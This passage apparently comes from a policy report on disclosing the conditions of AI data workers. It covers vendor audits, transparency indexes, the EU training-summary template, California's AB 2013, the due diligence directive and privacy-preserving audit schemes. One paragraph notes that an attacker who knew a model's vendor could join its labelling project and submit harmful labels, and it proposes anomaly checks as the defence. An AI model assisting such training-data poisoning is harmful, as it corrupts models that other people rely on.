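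**Industry standards.** The Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, published a common set of provenance fields in 2024. They include where data came from, how it was generated, where the consent documents are and what the licence allows. This would preserve several entries in the nurse's record, but the standard describes whole datasets and has no field for workers' pay. It also works only if every company in the chain keeps filling it in.

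**Vendor audits.** Unlike a journalist, a buyer can make access to payroll records a condition of the contract. But it may not investigate thoroughly, since fixing low pay could raise its own costs. In a modern slavery statement covering 2024, Amazon describes extending supplier audits in logistics, warehousing and construction. It evidently knows how to audit labour conditions, but the vendor screening for its cloud marketplace seems to leave them out. According to Silva, Microsoft has assessed human rights in its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers.

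In a letter described by PRI, a network of investors, investors asked companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Scale AI and Sama to disclose how they investigate working conditions, for instance through third-party human rights assessments.

Fairwork gives platforms up to two points for each of five principles, which are fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It draws on documents, worker surveys, and interviews with workers and managers. It awards a point only when it finds enough evidence, so a low score can mean that conditions are bad or that there wasn't enough proof that they are good. Scale AI has complained that parts of the evaluation are subjective. That complaint has some merit for a principle like fair management, but less for whether workers earn the minimum wage.

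Fairwork's ratings are the best public comparison of how platforms treat workers. They can't be used to trace data, because a platform may treat workers well on one client's project and badly on another's. Fairwork has also rated only four of the 30 suppliers that SOMO found.

Tatiana Dias, a journalist who writes for Tech Policy Press, spent a year studying the tasks that data-work platforms advertise. One Telus project, "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. Another project bought pictures and short videos of identity documents, paying Americans $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. The adverts showed the pay for each country but didn't name the buyer. Google is one of Telus's biggest clients, but that isn't evidence that it ordered the Egyptian videos.

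Dias learned much more by talking to workers and joining their online groups. Brazilians working through Appen were checking posts and advertisements for Meta, including claims about politics and floods. They had to judge 40 an hour for $3.50, and often received nothing. Some used ChatGPT for the work. The interviews revealed the client, the pay and the tools used, which an official audit might have missed.

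Interviews depend on people who take a risk by talking. Appen's terms tell workers not to discuss confidential information in outside groups. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms*, a report from Germany's development agency (GIZ, 2026), adds that confidentiality agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harm. Interviews also can't show how common an experience is, because nobody outside the platform has a full list of workers to sample from.

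Software can easily find answers that two workers copied from the same place, but AI-written text is harder to identify. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers came from a chatbot, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of human answers. It will flag 90 AI answers and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged answers were written by people. That may be accurate enough to estimate how much of a dataset is AI-written, after correcting for the error rates, but not to justify refusing to pay someone.

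A different test can show that a model was trained on particular data. A vendor generates 1,000 random phrases, picks one at random and hides it in the data before delivery. After training, the vendor measures the probability the model assigns to each phrase. If the model wasn't trained on the data, the hidden phrase has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable.

The tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which developers often withhold, and the phrase must appear often enough for the model to learn it. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the developer left the data out. The method also works better for demonstrations than for comparisons, because in ordinary RLHF a chatbot learns from a reward model's scores and may never train directly on the text the worker judged.

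### What developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic revealed more about their data workers in 2022 than they usually do now. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's 2022 paper both named the companies that supplied the workers and gave their approximate number. OpenAI also published parts of its instructions to workers and the results of a voluntary survey that included their nationalities.

The companies' 2025 system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models, are much vaguer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 lists information from "human trainers and researchers" among several kinds of data. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 mentions data-labelling services and paid contractors. It says Anthropic works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working practices, and refers readers to the wellness standards in the company's supplier agreement. Neither card names a vendor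 or gives a wage that anyone could check.

In 2022 human feedback was a research result, and other researchers needed the details to judge it, but by 2025 it had become an expensive input that competitors wanted to copy. This probably explains much of the change, though no developer has said so.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of developers. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each one discloses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because 55 of the questions were new and the researchers had made others stricter. The number of companies submitting their own reports also fell, from 14 to seven.

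Three of the questions concern data work: the five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions given to those sources, and how the workers are paid, where they live and what protections they have. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, *Amazon Transparency Report* and *Meta Transparency Report* give each company a zero on all three. These scores are consistent with Silva's statement that the companies refused in 2025 to reveal which annotation services they used.

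Google gave the most detailed refusal, arguing that information about its sources could help attackers reconstruct or manipulate the training data. On working conditions, it cited guidelines it had developed with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, which include paying everyone above the local living wage. It did not say what the people who worked on Gemini 2.5 had earned. Amazon explained what it uses human feedback for but not who supplies it, and Meta answered each question only with "Not disclosed".

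Mistral and Midjourney also scored zero on the three questions, since they scored zero on all 34 questions about how companies build their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three points each in that part. IBM must have earned all 34, because its total of 95 equals the sum of the highest scores in the index's three parts.

IBM's result shows that a company can meet the standard, but it is weaker evidence about working conditions. A company earns the point on pay and protections by disclosing them, even if they are terrible, or by admitting that it doesn't know what they are. In the 2024 edition, several companies improved their scores by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data.

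Politicians have had little more success. In 2023 eight American politicians wrote to nine companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI, about their data workers. Computer Weekly reported that about 24 unions and civil society groups later complained that the companies had not answered adequately.

### The EU's template for training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary must cover every stage of training, including later stages that use human feedback.

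Data work appears in section 2.6, "Other sources of data". Its examples include datasets labelled by people the developer commissioned and human-generated data from reinforcement learning. The developer ticks yes or no and, if yes, describes the data in its own words. There is no field for vendors, workers' countries, pay or consent. Section 2.2.2 covers private datasets bought from third parties, and developers must name these datasets only if their use is already public knowledge.

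According to the notice, the summary should help copyright holders, people whose personal data is in the training set, consumers, researchers and companies that build on the model. The notice does not list workers among them. The nurse in Nairobi could learn from a summary that a developer bought human feedback, but not whether that feedback included hers.

Developers who release a model on or after 2 August 2025 must publish a summary of its training data when they release it, and those with older models have until August 2027. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce this rule on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

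Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark shows how little a developer may disclose about data work. Meta writes that "external vendor networks" and its own staff curated and enriched the data, but names no vendor. It answers "No" under section 2.6, for which the template gives commissioned labels as an example, so a reader who looked there would wrongly conclude that Meta had used none. Meta could argue that it had already covered the vendors' work under section 2.2.2, where it again mentions "external vendor networks", because the template tells developers to report each dataset only once.

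The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for these summaries and grades them. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complains that many are vague and hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act. The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August. It has since found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, but still counts 46 models without one. The threat of fines may have encouraged companies to publish, though new models also added to the total.

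| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad, Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Nova 2 Lite, Amazon | C+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark, Meta | C | D+ |

The grades cover the whole summary, so a developer can get a good grade without treating its data workers well or even describing them. The lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) marks each part separately. Amazon's description of synthetic and other data, the part that would include human feedback, scored 49% for completeness and zero for how well readers could understand it.

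Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) published the grading method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The method tests a summary against the AI Act's aims, which don't include protecting workers, so even a perfect summary could leave out everything in the nurse's record.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train them. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, what kinds of labels they have and whether they contain personal information.

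The law covers datasets that a developer paid someone to create, since it makes no exception for them. It defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning, so it should cover human feedback too. It does not require anything about working conditions.

The phrase "sources or owners" may also let developers avoid naming vendors. If every worker and vendor has assigned their rights, a developer could truthfully answer that it owns the data. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that answer as a proper summary.

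Meta has posted a statement whose headings closely follow the law's topics. Meta says most of its training data has no labels, but that any labels "might show things like sentiment, topic, safety, relevance, image captions or human ratings". People may therefore have rated some of the data, but the statement doesn't specify how many people or which company hired them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in its own development disclosure that its methods for testing AI services may include human evaluation.

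AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. The state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices, and a vague summary would be harder to challenge than a missing one.

### Supply-chain law after the EU's cuts

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and act on them. It is the only one of these three laws that deals with the treatment of workers. The rights it protects include a living wage for employees and an adequate living income for the self-employed, so a vendor can't escape it by classifying people as contractors.

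The EU cut the directive back in early 2026, before companies had to comply with it. It originally covered European companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. It now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. Companies must comply from July 2029. The EU also capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and removed common rules on when victims can sue.

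Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are large enough to remain covered. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are covered will depend on their European sales, and most data vendors will be too small. A covered developer would still have to consider conditions at its vendors, because they supply a service that goes into its product.

Another of the cuts could weaken that duty. A company may demand information from a business partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it can't reasonably get it another way. A vendor with 30,000 contractors and a few hundred employees would probably fall below that threshold. Only the vendor has its payroll, so a developer could justify asking for it, but a reluctant developer could use the rule as an excuse not to.

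| | EU template | AB 2013 | Due diligence directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned data | Yes, described in the developer's words | Yes, in a high-level summary | Through the supplier's treatment of workers |
| Human feedback | Yes, by name | Probably, as part of fine-tuning | Through the supplier's treatment of workers |
| Workers' conditions | No | No | Yes |
| When it applies | New models since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From July 2029 |

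The directive doesn't require companies to publish their list of vendors or link those vendors to a model. It could lead Meta to discover that a vendor underpays people, while workers at that vendor still don't know that the client is Meta. Silva also suggests that governments require AI companies to be open about data work when they bid for public contracts. This requirement could start before 2029.

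### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping some of the record secret. Competitors can learn what a model does badly from detailed instructions, and can use a vendor's name to find the same experts. xAI made a trade-secrets argument when it sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. That argument is much weaker for workers' pay and countries, because a competitor learns little from knowing that a developer's workers in Kenya earned at least $9 an hour.

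Google's worry about attackers is also partly reasonable. Someone who knew which vendor was training a model and had seen the instructions could join the project and submit harmful labels. But secrecy is a poor defence when vendors recruit openly and workers can sometimes guess the client. Checking the labels for unusual patterns would protect Google even if the vendor's name leaked, and it requires the persistent worker codes that a good provenance record contains.

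Developers could tell the public the countries, pay ranges and general purposes, and disclose the vendors and instructions only to a regulator or auditor bound by confidentiality. The EU template already varies the detail it requires by type of data, also to protect confidential information.

Cost is a weaker objection than it appears. If one record takes 2,000 bytes, ten million take 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Most of the expense would come from getting dozens of vendors to record the same facts in the same way, and from having lawyers check old contracts. Wan and colleagues allowed four to six weeks for preparing a report, and one company told them its team was too busy. Preparing a report could be a burden for a small company, but that explanation is hard to take seriously from one that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on data.

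An auditor can also check a random sample of workers instead of every record. If 5% of the workers on a project never saw the consent text, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A developer could start with new projects and leave old data alone, much as the EU lets companies explain gaps in the summaries for models released before August 2025.

### Tracing data without exposing workers

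The most serious objection is the risk to workers. An auditor could use a record to find the nurse, but a vendor could use the same record to punish her for complaining, and a government could use one to identify someone who labelled political material. Leaks are a realistic danger, as Scale AI's exposed spreadsheets and the Mercor breach showed, and attaching names to every judgment would make the next leak worse.

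Replacing a worker's name with a code helps protect their identity, but not enough if the same code is used for every developer. Two developers could combine their files and learn that N-4817 works for both. A code also gives little protection to someone who can be identified by other details, such as the only Icelandic heart specialist on a project.

An independent organisation could hold the link between codes and people. A professional body, a union or an escrow company might do this, and it would work roughly as follows:

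1. When a worker joins, the organisation receives a contact address but no passport, interview or work.
2. It issues a different code for each developer, so that developers can't match their files.
3. The developer receives the judgments with that code and a few broad facts, such as region and pay band.
4. An auditor chooses codes at random. The organisation forwards questions to those workers and returns their answers without names.

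The vendor would still know who the workers are, because it has to pay them. But it could not choose which ones the auditor hears from or find out who had replied. If a worker's answer contradicted the payroll, the auditor could examine the records of a larger group, so that the vendor couldn't tell who had complained.

Published figures need a minimum group size. With a minimum of 20 people, for example, the Icelandic specialist would be counted among "doctors in northern Europe". This makes the figures less precise and could also hide a small group with unusually bad pay, so the auditor should see figures for smaller groups than the public does.

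Workers could also get a digitally signed receipt for each batch, stating the date, the pay and the permitted uses. The nurse could keep hers private, without anyone publishing her name, and show it only if she needed to prove that a developer had used her work against the terms. Lehrman and Sage had similar evidence by luck, because Fiverr had saved their messages.

These designs have drawbacks. The organisation holding the codes would be a target for hackers and court orders, so it should store as little as possible and delete old links on a fixed schedule. Coded data is usually still personal data under the GDPR if someone can reconnect it to a person. If vendors paid the organisation directly, it would have a reason to please them, so a levy on developers would be safer. The organisation also could not correct a false entry made at the start. For example, if the nurse works through a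 rented account, the auditor's questions will go to the account's owner in Canada.
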